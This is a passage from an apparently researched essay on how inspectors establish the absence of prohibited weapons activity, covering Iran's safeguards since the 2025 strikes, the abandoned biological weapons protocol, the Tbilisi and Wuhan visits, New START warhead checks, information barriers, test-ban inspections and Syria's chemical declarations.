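If the agency is right about Turquzabad, leftovers of the programme were stored in a warehouse on the edge of Tehran in December 2015, when the agency reported no credible indications of diversion. That statement accurately described what the agency knew, but inspectors had never been to the warehouse. The later finds don't contradict the claim that weapons work had stopped by 2009, because old equipment could have been stored there without being used.

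### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Inspectors were losing access well before the war. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the agency has had no complementary access there since. It also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so it no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the United States later joined, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

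The inspectors returned for a time. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement that month, after the board passed another resolution. Further American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 halted inspections again.

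The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so that stock could be enough for about ten if enriched further. The agency no longer knows how much of it still exists or where it is. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but such images can't show what the vehicles carried.

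Since the February attacks, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June, September and October 2026. Their clean results there provide no evidence about the enriched uranium. In June Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which Iran would have diluted its stock under IAEA supervision as part of a final deal, but Trump declared it over three weeks later, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the agency's November report.

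The board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, its first referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). It had held back in June 2025 to give Iran more time (UK Government 2026, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*). In November the agency told member states that it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It could not rule out diversion by Iran (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the board's meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

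Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the UN nuclear agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites.

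Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than North Korea's was in 1993. A government that had diverted uranium would keep inspectors out, but so might one that had diverted nothing and feared that revealing the uranium's location would guide the next air strike. The refusal still leaves other governments without any assurance. If inspectors return and find all 440.9 kg, they can largely settle the question of diversion. If bombs scattered or buried part of it, inspectors will face the same problem as in Iraq, where nobody could prove how much the Iraqi government had destroyed.

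### The broader conclusion

The IAEA's strongest claim about absence is the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. No single inspection could support it. The agency's analysts compare a state's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments, looking for inconsistencies such as purchases of equipment that no declared plant needs. This makes inspectors more likely to go to the right site. Ordinary inspections of declared sites barely affect that likelihood. Because the agency keeps its evaluations of individual states confidential, outsiders can't estimate the detection probability behind the conclusion.

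For 2024, the IAEA reported drawing the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, including Morocco for the first time. It was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared material or activities, and could vouch only for their declared material. A state with the protocol in force may still wait years for the broader conclusion while the agency builds up a picture of its nuclear activities.

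The conclusion covers one calendar year, and the agency has to draw it again for the next. The agency has no separate procedure for revoking it. If inspectors lose access or find something they can't explain, the agency leaves the conclusion out of its next annual statement. If the problem amounts to a breach of the safeguards agreement, the board can refer the state to the Security Council. A year without the conclusion does not mean that the agency has found a violation, and the 61 states still under evaluation are not all suspected of one.

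States that have received the conclusion usually get fewer routine inspections of their declared material, because the agency considers it less likely that they have a hidden plant to process anything they divert. Reducing inspections is sensible if the conclusion is right, but a mistaken conclusion means the state faces less scrutiny at its declared sites too, and the agency depends more on satellite images, trade data and tips to discover the mistake.

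## Biological weapons: the abandoned protocol and voluntary visits, 1994–2026

Nuclear inspectors can count declared uranium and look for particles that survive a demolition, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When governments negotiated it in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments doubted that germ weapons had much military value or that anyone could verify a ban on them. The convention's only permanent staff is a support unit of a few people in Geneva. Members are supposed to send the unit yearly reports on their laboratories, but only about half do, and nobody visits the laboratories to check the reports.

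A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

### Why absence is hard to show in biology

Inspectors can learn a lot by weighing uranium but little by weighing a bacterial culture, because the culture can grow. With enough food and space, a bacterium that divides every 30 minutes would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. A state can therefore keep a few vials in a freezer and grow the rest when it wants them, so there may be no stockpile or missing material for inspectors to detect.

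A violator can also remove evidence quickly. Vaccine makers sterilise their fermenters with steam between batches, and the same procedure can kill a culture within hours. Genetic traces may last longer, but they prove little at a plant that has a legitimate reason to handle the same species. The fermenters are also dual-use, as inspectors learned after misjudging Iraq's Al Hakam plant.

The hardest problem is intent. The convention judges agents by purpose and amount, a test that CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls the "general purpose criterion". Unlike a list, this criterion covers even agents that nobody has discovered yet. But it also means that two laboratories could run the same aerosol experiment on the same animals, one legally to develop a vaccine and the other illegally to design a weapon. An inspector who watched both experiments could not tell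 them apart without also knowing how much agent each laboratory makes, what happens to it, and whether anyone is really developing a vaccine.

### From VEREX to a draft protocol

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures. Twelve were off-site, such as tracking scientific publications and taking satellite images, and nine were on-site, such as interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations of staff. Pearson (1997), who had run Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, describes their work in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*.

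The experts found no single measure that could settle whether a country was complying, and had more confidence in combinations of measures. In one evaluation, they explained that an audit would be more useful alongside interviews, equipment checks, samples and declarations, because inspectors could work out what normal activity looked like and see whether the evidence was consistent.

Governments disagreed about how intrusive visits should be. India proposed unannounced visits to any site, declared or not, with full access. Brazil wanted to keep routine inspections to a minimum because members would probably have to declare so many facilities. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft legally binding measures. The group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete text in the spring of 2001.

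| Measure in the 2001 draft | When it would happen | What the host controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Regularly, covering biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and work with certain agents | The host wrote it |
| Random visit | By lot among declared sites, with two weeks' notice | How much access to give up to four visitors over two days |
| Clarification visit | When questions about a declaration remained unanswered | Whether to accept the visit |
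| Investigation | After an accusation of a violation | Managed access, much as under the chemical weapons treaty |

The draft protocol would have made investigations harder to start than chemical challenge inspections. A majority of the new organisation's council would have had to approve any investigation of a suspect facility, whereas a chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

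Random selection gave every declared site a chance of being visited, but the host had the final say over where visitors went within the site. The host could show them the offices and a clean production hall, keep them out of a laboratory, and still comply with the rules.

Several governments had tried such visits in the 1990s. Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a vaccine plant, Britain held practice inspections at several kinds of site and ran another exercise with Brazil, and Australia held its own. The reports were mostly favourable. Hosts found that they could protect commercial secrets with some preparation, and visitors often learned more from records and conversations with staff than from the equipment. But like Britain's chemical exercises, these trials had honest hosts, so they did not measure how often visitors would catch a dishonest one.

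### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft even with changes. In his statement, published by the US State Department (2001), he argued that the approach that had worked for many other weapons would not work for biological ones. A senior official in Washington said the draft "added nothing to our verification capabilities", according to another US State Department (2001) report that day.

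The draft protocol allowed at most 120 visits a year. Suppose that members declared 1,000 sites and that all 120 visits were random. A violator working at a declared site would have a 12% chance of a visit in any year. If a visit on the host's terms had a one-in-five chance of exposing the violation, the detection probability would be 2.4% a year, and a year without a detection would lower a 20% suspicion of a violation only to 19.6%. Random visits would have no chance of finding a violation at an undeclared site. A violator could also cite its clean results as proof of compliance.

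A secret American experiment had already shown how small an undeclared site could be. The New York Times reported in September 2001 that the Pentagon had bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert for about $1.6 million. Its staff made a harmless substitute for anthrax. The Pentagon wanted to find out whether such a plant would be detectable.

Mahley also argued that the draft would put national security and trade secrets at risk, and the drug industry had strong reasons to agree. A visitor who sees a competitor's chemical reactor still has to work out the process, but many biotechnology companies depend on a living production strain that can be copied by growing it. A few cells on a swab could be enough to copy a strain that took years to develop, and a patent is little help against a factory in a country that doesn't enforce it. Even without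 samples, visitors could learn the recipe for a growth medium, the yield of a process or the existence of an unannounced product. Companies doing nothing prohibited would face these risks every year, and many of the risks would fall on American companies because the United States had so much of the industry.

The fear of swabs applied more to investigations than to random visits, which did not include compulsory sampling. The host's control over access would also have protected most other secrets, but it would have made a visit that found nothing wrong less informative.

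The government also had secrets. The same newspaper report revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well such bombs worked. The United States said the project was defensive, but foreign visitors who came across it would have had to rely on an American official's assurance that it was.

The United States promised to develop other ideas in place of the protocol, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported. The talks collapsed, though they might have failed anyway because some countries wanted looser controls on biotechnology exports in return for accepting inspections.

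### The case for imperfect visits

Supporters of the draft replied that the American government had judged visits by a standard they were never meant to meet. Seven years earlier, Mahley himself had told the special conference that a protocol could provide "an official benchmark for identifying discrepancies" and a way to ask about them. A visit can identify a discrepancy without proving compliance. If a site declares a small veterinary laboratory and the visitors find large fermenters, governments can ask what the fermenters are for.

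Pearson adds, drawing on the chemical treaty, that routine visits may drive cheaters out of declared plants. That would make cheating harder, because a programme hidden inside a working vaccine factory gets trained staff, equipment, raw materials and an explanation for all of them. A programme that has to move elsewhere must acquire and explain everything separately, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to notice it.

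Deterrence also looks better over longer periods. With a 2.4% chance of detection each year, visits would deter only a state that expected to lose about 40 times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain. If each year's chance were independent, the probability of detection over ten years would be about 22%, and an expected loss of less than four times the gain would be enough to deter. The chances would not be fully independent, because a trick that fools one team may fool the next. Still, the calculation suggests that visits would worry a government planning a large, permanent programme at declared sites much more than one planning a small, brief effort in a warehouse.

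On trade secrets, one of the VEREX summaries noted that drug and vaccine plants already accept regular visits from health regulators. These visits show that a company can let outsiders check its production without losing its business, though industry could object that an inspection team, unlike a regulator, might include experts from a rival country.

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, written soon after the American withdrawal, urged the negotiators to continue because their 1994 mandate had no time limit, but they did not. The American argument gave good reason to think that visits that found no discrepancies would have been a poor basis for claiming that prohibited activity was absent. It was a much weaker argument against having visits at all, since governments could have used any discrepancies found without treating a lack of them as proof of absence.

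### Tbilisi, 2018

Without a protocol, any visit depended on an invitation. In 2013, France invited other members' experts to examine how it carried out the convention, in the first of what became known as peer reviews. Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Germany later held similar exercises. These hosts were not under serious suspicion, so the visits were mainly a way to compare practice and build trust.

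In the autumn of 2018, Russian officials claimed that the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, a Georgian public health laboratory built with American money, was a cover for American biological weapons work. They cited documents released by a former Georgian security minister and alleged that 73 people had died in a drug trial there. Georgia invited foreign experts to see the centre, and 22 experts from 17 countries made a two-day visit in November. Russia declined Georgia's invitation to take part.

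The hosts gave the experts access to the whole site, showed them documents and let them question staff. The experts reported nothing inconsistent with a legitimate public health laboratory. This was reasonable evidence that the centre was not a weapons factory in November 2018, because specialists who can enter every room are unlikely to overlook large fermenters, drying machinery or equipment for filling bombs. It was weaker evidence against small-scale weapons research, since the host had set the date and a few vials would have been easy to move. A tour of the building also couldn't establish how patients had died years earlier. Determining that would have required medical records and perhaps interviews with their doctors and families.

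Georgia's openness is some evidence of its innocence, because a guilty host would have taken a considerable risk by opening every room. But Russia, the main accuser, wasn't there and went on making its accusations. A clean result would have been more convincing to everyone else if a Russian expert had been allowed to pick the rooms, because that expert would have had every reason to search hard. It might not have convinced Moscow, judging by what Soviet officials concluded from their tour of derelict American sites in 1991.

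### Wuhan, 2021

The team that visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology in February 2021 had even less power than the biological protocol would have given it, because the World Health Organization (WHO) had no right to enter a laboratory or demand its records. The team was part of a joint study by the WHO and China, with 17 international and 17 Chinese experts, of where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. The study concerned health rather than arms control, and a laboratory accident would not in itself have violated the convention.

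The international experts arrived in Wuhan on 14 January, spent two weeks in quarantine and went to the institute on 3 February, about 14 months after the first known cases. They spent about three and a half hours there, seeing parts of the institute and talking with its scientists, who said that they had not held the virus before the outbreak and that antibody tests on the staff had been negative. The experts did not search the freezers, compare laboratory notebooks with sequencing data or examine the underlying test results, and they did not obtain the institute's virus database, which it had taken offline in 2019.

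In March the joint report called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". It gave three main reasons: there was no record of a closely related virus in any laboratory before December 2019, the laboratories in Wuhan were well managed, and staff had reported no matching illness. The team's evidence about the institute was largely what the institute's scientists had told the team. That could support a statement that the team had found no evidence of an incident, but "extremely unlikely" is a stronger claim, about whether an incident happened.

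The visitors heard the answers that a laboratory would give if it had never held the virus, but a laboratory that had held it and wanted to hide the fact might have given the same answers. If the visit had a 5% chance of revealing an accident that had happened, finding no evidence of one should barely have changed any reader's estimate of how likely an accident was.

When the report came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that it had not assessed the possibility of a laboratory incident extensively enough and that the experts had reported difficulty getting raw data. In July he said there had been a premature push to rule that possibility out and asked for audits of laboratories in Wuhan, which China refused. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to include the laboratory hypothesis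 only if the report did not recommend specific studies to pursue it.

A later WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals. It said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information the group had requested about the laboratories' work and safety conditions. China also withheld information about early patients and animals sold in markets, so its refusal to open the laboratory records isn't evidence for a laboratory accident in particular. But outsiders have not been able to check the most useful evidence, which is records made before anyone knew they would matter.

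### The working group, 2022–2026

Members of the convention returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus and was supposed to finish by the end of 2025. It failed to adopt a final report that December, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recounts. The members' annual meeting that followed lasted a day because Russia blocked its agenda.

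Meanwhile, the United States had appeared to change its position. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a meaningful opportunity for those who wanted a stronger convention. A month later, the United States (2025) spoke more broadly to a UN committee of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation.

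American officials presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end without connecting it to AI. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system, and the United States circulated no paper explaining it.

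Software could still help choose which sites to visit, the problem that defeated random visits. The VEREX experts thought that tracking publications could reveal inconsistencies and help direct inspections, and a computer can now read far more papers, shipping records and declarations than a small office could. But if a system screened 10,000 facilities, five of them weapons sites, and flagged 90% of the weapons sites and 1% of the others, it would flag four or five weapons sites and about 100 other facilities. To separate them, somebody would have to ask questions, read records and visit, which the convention still gives nobody the right to do. Lentzos (2025), a researcher at King's College London who had been one of the visitors to Tbilisi, welcomes the new interest in verification, including by AI, as a chance to modernise the convention, but says in *Statement on Biological Weapons* that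 any system must reinforce confidence and cooperation.

By February 2026 delegates broadly agreed that the next review conference should create a further group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. The United States wanted to limit the group to the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while many others wanted a wider scope. Delegates also disagreed over whether the group could consider legally binding measures. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*, a Serbian newspaper report.

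Delegates at the August session compromised on scope. A United Nations transcript records the Dutch facilitator proposing three topics modelled on the convention's first article: prohibited activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. Delegates accepted the wording. By the end of the session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole document, and delegates still disagreed about export restrictions and when decisions should require consensus.

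The working group's tenth and last scheduled session is on 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14–16 December is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if the group failed to agree. If it does agree, the review conference can set up the new group, which would then start discussing what verification might involve. The working group's chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, wants the 2027 conference to put as much of the package as possible into effect at once, because the following review conference would be in 2032, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

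## Measurements that replace a direct look: warheads and nuclear test sites

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes establish a fact about an object without the host uncovering it, because plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays that pass through cloth, plastic and thin metal. Biological inspectors have no instrument that can determine what a laboratory is for.

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors relied on measurements in place of a direct look. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

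### Counting covered warheads

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Each warhead sits inside a reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. The treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a missile as a warhead, whatever was inside.

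The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure. Within an hour of the inspectors naming a base, the host had to stop moving missiles out of it and could not start work on their front ends. The host then prepared the chosen missile's front end out of sight and could cover each cone. Because the host could have used this time to remove a warhead, the inspectors could check the room beforehand, watch or seal the exits, and check the room again afterwards. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered cones from within five metres.

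Sometimes the front end also carried objects that the host declared to be non-nuclear. The host had to satisfy the inspectors that this was true, and could choose to do so with a neutron detector. The inspectors picked the point to measure, and the host's escort took the readings while they watched. The escort also measured the background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile. If the average background count was B, the object passed if its own average count was no higher than:

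B + 4√B, rounded up

With a background of 100, the pass mark is 140. Each average comes from two readings, so chance alone typically makes the two averages differ by about √B, or 10 counts. A harmless object would therefore fail only about three times in 100,000. An object that added 80 counts would pass roughly once in a thousand tests. The annex normally requires a background below 450, because a higher background would let an object emit more neutrons without failing.

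A pass was good evidence that the object was not a plutonium warhead. It was weaker evidence that the object was not a uranium warhead, because uranium emits far fewer neutrons. This limitation matters less for modern missile warheads, which generally contain plutonium.

All this supported a narrow claim, that the chosen missile carried no more warheads than the host had declared. Choosing the missile at random extended the claim to the rest of the force. Suppose a country declares 400 missiles with one warhead each and secretly adds warheads to 40 of them. If inspectors checked ten missiles a year, each chosen at random, they would have about a 65% chance of checking at least one of the 40. If the country cheated on only four missiles, the chance would be about 10%, but extra warheads on four missiles would hardly alter the balance between arsenals of this size.

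The claim did not cover warheads in storage. New START did not limit these or require either country to reveal anything about them (Podvig, 2023, *Menzingen Verification Experiment*). Both governments accepted this gap in return for the inspections.

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their New START inspections in 2011, according to the American government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports that together they carried out more than 300 in ten years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia refused to let them restart and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States barred Russian inspectors in response.

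New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026), the American and Russian arsenals were then under no binding limits, and no negotiations to replace those limits were under way. Later that month an American official denied that the two countries had informally agreed to keep observing the limits (RFE/RL's *New START*).

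The State Department still estimated that Russia had not "significantly" exceeded the limits, as Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The warhead part of the estimate has therefore probably become less certain since inspections stopped.

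Podvig and several partner organisations tested a similar approach for storage sites in March 2023, when they held a mock inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. The imaginary treaty required each country to remove all nuclear weapons from stores near the aircraft or missiles that would deliver them. Since even one weapon in such a store would be a violation, the inspectors didn't need to know how many weapons the host had or how they worked. They used two kinds of radiation measurement to check that items at the site were not nuclear. Like Britain's practice inspections for chemical weapons, the exercise had an honest host and did not measure the chance of detection.

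### A device that answers yes or no

Verifying that a country has dismantled a warhead is harder. The country could present a fake and keep the real one, so inspectors need evidence that the object in front of them is a real warhead. But they can't measure it freely, because a full record of its gamma rays could reveal design secrets.

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe one that works as follows:

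1. The host presents the object in a closed container.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming through the container.
3. Software checks whether these energies match the radioactive material that the host has declared.
4. A green light means that the material is present. A red light means that it is absent or that there is too little of it.
5. The device deletes the measurements.

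Britain and Norway began working together in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without them had collaborated on this kind of research. They swapped roles for their main exercise, in June 2009. Norwegians played the hosts, who were dismantling a bomb, and Britons played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt, which stood in for plutonium so that nobody could give away real secrets.

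The hosts confiscated phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector, shrouded sensitive objects and marked off forbidden areas. They collected and read the inspectors' notepads. The hosts supplied the equipment for the secure area, and their staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors watched. To stop the hosts from swapping a seal, the inspectors added glitter set in adhesive, photographed the random pattern and later compared the photographs on their own computer.

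The inspectors used the information barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the objects declared as the bomb and its containers had gone through the whole dismantling process. But they could not confirm that the object declared as the bomb had really been one, a difficulty the two governments call the "initialisation problem".

The inspectors needed the barrier only for the container that supposedly held the bomb or its core. They checked all the others with ordinary radiation detectors, because a container with nothing radioactive in it holds no nuclear secret. In this respect, absence is easier to verify than presence. The main weakness was that the inspectors could not seal shrouded tools that the hosts still needed for the work. Any of these could have hidden a shielded container for taking material out of the building.

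A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors. This time Britain was the host, at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and its team had instructions to put security first. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recounts that the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not find out how the containers were made. When they left, they could not identify how a host might divert material or rule out that the host could fool the detector. If they had then used an information barrier there, they would have had little idea how far to trust a green light from it.

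Both teams ended the 2009 exercise with high confidence despite what they called obvious weaknesses in the procedures. They also grew friendlier during the week. The two governments later warned that inspectors may mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in their own ability to detect cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American and British dismantling exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which participants found that confidence can also disappear quickly.

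### Trusting the device

Each side has a different reason to distrust an information barrier. The inspectors must confirm that the device measures the object and has no hidden switch that turns the light green, which is called authentication. The host must confirm that the device doesn't store or transmit secrets, which is called certification. These needs conflict because either side could tamper with the device if left alone with it, and the host can't let inspectors take away a component that has processed data from a real weapon.

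New START largely avoided the conflict by using a detector that only counted neutrons. Whichever country supplied the detector, the other could partly dismantle it to see how it worked. The two sides then kept it in sealed containers and could test it with a neutron source of known strength.

Norway and Britain jointly designed their barrier and built it from cheap, replaceable modules. The inspectors could ask the host to swap a module and then examine the one it had removed. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one copy, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors would use it; otherwise, they would take it apart. If the host had rigged two or more, they would always take at least one of them apart. This works only if the inspectors can recognise the tampering.

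In 2009 the two teams only simulated authentication and certification. They later developed the barrier to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade by comparing the amounts of two isotopes. In 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. In 2015 they still regarded it as a research tool. The test also didn't measure how much plutonium was present, so a host might have got a green light with much less than a bomb contains.

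### Comparing two warheads

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For example, suppose a host has two closed cups of marbles and wants to prove that they contain the same number without revealing the number. If each cup contains 30, the host prepares two closed bags of 70. The inspector decides which bag goes with which cup, the host pours each pair together, and the inspector counts 100 marbles both times. The inspector can't tell from these totals how many marbles each cup held.

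If the cups contained 30 and 20, the host would need bags of 70 and 80, and the inspector would have a 50% chance of pairing the cups and bags wrongly and exposing the trick. After five rounds with new bags, a cheating host would have about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

In a warhead inspection, a beam of neutrons passes through each object being compared and into a set of gel-filled detectors, where the neutrons create tiny bubbles. The host preloads each detector with enough bubbles to bring it to an agreed total if the object is genuine. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. If the objects match, every detector shows about the same total and the resulting image is blank. If part of one object is missing or made of a different material, some totals are usually too high or too low. The detectors have no electronics, so neither side has to worry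 about hidden software.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Glaser and colleagues demonstrated the method with steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different comparison method in 2018, using high-energy photons to identify particular isotopes. This second method distinguished mock weapon parts containing depleted uranium from fakes made with lead.

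Each method needs a reference warhead that the inspectors trust. If the reference is fake, a perfect match shows only that the host has two identical fakes. Inspectors could take the reference from a deployed missile that they choose at short notice, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. New START inspectors already chose missiles this way, but inspectors would also have to track the reference warhead from then on, using seals and cameras like those in the British and Norwegian exercises.

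### Looking for a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. A network of about 300 sensor stations already monitors for signs of them, and inspectors would investigate suspicious events on the ground, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The treaty is not in force because several of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

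Under the treaty, a government could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve it, and the inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. They would need to hurry because some of the best evidence is radioactive gas that seeps up through cracks in the rock and decays. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and argon-37 about 35 days. After 60 days, about 0.03% of the xenon-133 would remain, compared with about 30% of the argon-37.

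The host could shroud equipment and limit radiation measurements and samples to those relevant to a nuclear explosion. Limiting measurements and samples this way weakens an inspection much less than restricting chemical inspectors to listed substances does, because a state can invent a new nerve agent but can't change which isotopes a nuclear explosion produces.

The host could also declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometres each, covering no more than 50 square kilometres in total. A guilty host would presumably put one over the test shaft. But no point in a site of that size can be more than about 1.1 kilometres from its edge, and inspectors could place instruments along the edge to detect aftershocks. Gas, however, might escape only near the middle. If the inspectors could show that they needed to go in, the host would have to admit some of them for specific tasks.

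The organisation preparing for the treaty tested these procedures in Jordan in November and December 2014. Inspectors spent five weeks searching an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea, using 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits. No nuclear explosion had taken place there, so the organisers simulated the evidence. The exercise therefore mainly tested whether a large team could carry out such a search.

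### Questions that suit an instrument

An instrument can replace a direct look when the violation has a physical property that the host can't easily remove or disguise. Plutonium emits neutrons even when it is covered, and uranium work leaves particles that IAEA inspectors can collect. Biological weapons work may have no such property.

Indirect measurements also work better when the host can't easily skew them in its favour. Under New START, a host could gain by hiding a warhead but not by adding a fake one, so inspectors only had to count cones. Under a dismantling agreement, a host could gain by presenting a fake, so inspectors would need a trusted reference and an unbroken record of where the object had been.

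The two sides must also agree before the inspection on what question the measurement should answer and what result counts as a pass. New START inspectors could judge a result in minutes because negotiators had already settled the formula, the distance to the object and who would hold the detector. The Norwegian inspectors in 2010 had no such agreement about the building or its containers, and they spent much of their visit trying to find out what they would be measuring. Privacy-preserving checks on AI chips would also require agreement on the question and the passing result beforehand.

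## Syria: chemical inspections before and after the change of government, 2013–2026

Chemical inspectors in Syria could detect traces of nerve agent through laboratory tests, but for 11 years the government they were investigating largely controlled where they took samples and whom they questioned. In December 2024 rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. The new government had little reason to protect his secrets and began opening military sites and archives to the OPCW, the organisation that verifies the chemical weapons treaty. What inspectors have found since then provides a partial check on their conclusions under Assad.

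### The 2013 declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, killing at least 1,144 people by a Syrian human rights group's count (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It also declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a blog on Middle Eastern politics.

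Ships carried the declared chemicals out of Syria in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. This deprived a government at war of a very large arsenal. But as Al-Bab points out, the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, while people on social media claimed that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

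The Assad government later acknowledged that the list was incomplete. In 2014 it declared other items, including a plant for making the poison ricin. That April the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look for further gaps.

### Access under Assad

The team had stronger formal rights than the treaty normally gives inspectors. In a September 2013 decision backed by the UN Security Council, the OPCW's Executive Council required Syria to let inspectors into any site immediately. Other member states could also name sites they suspected.

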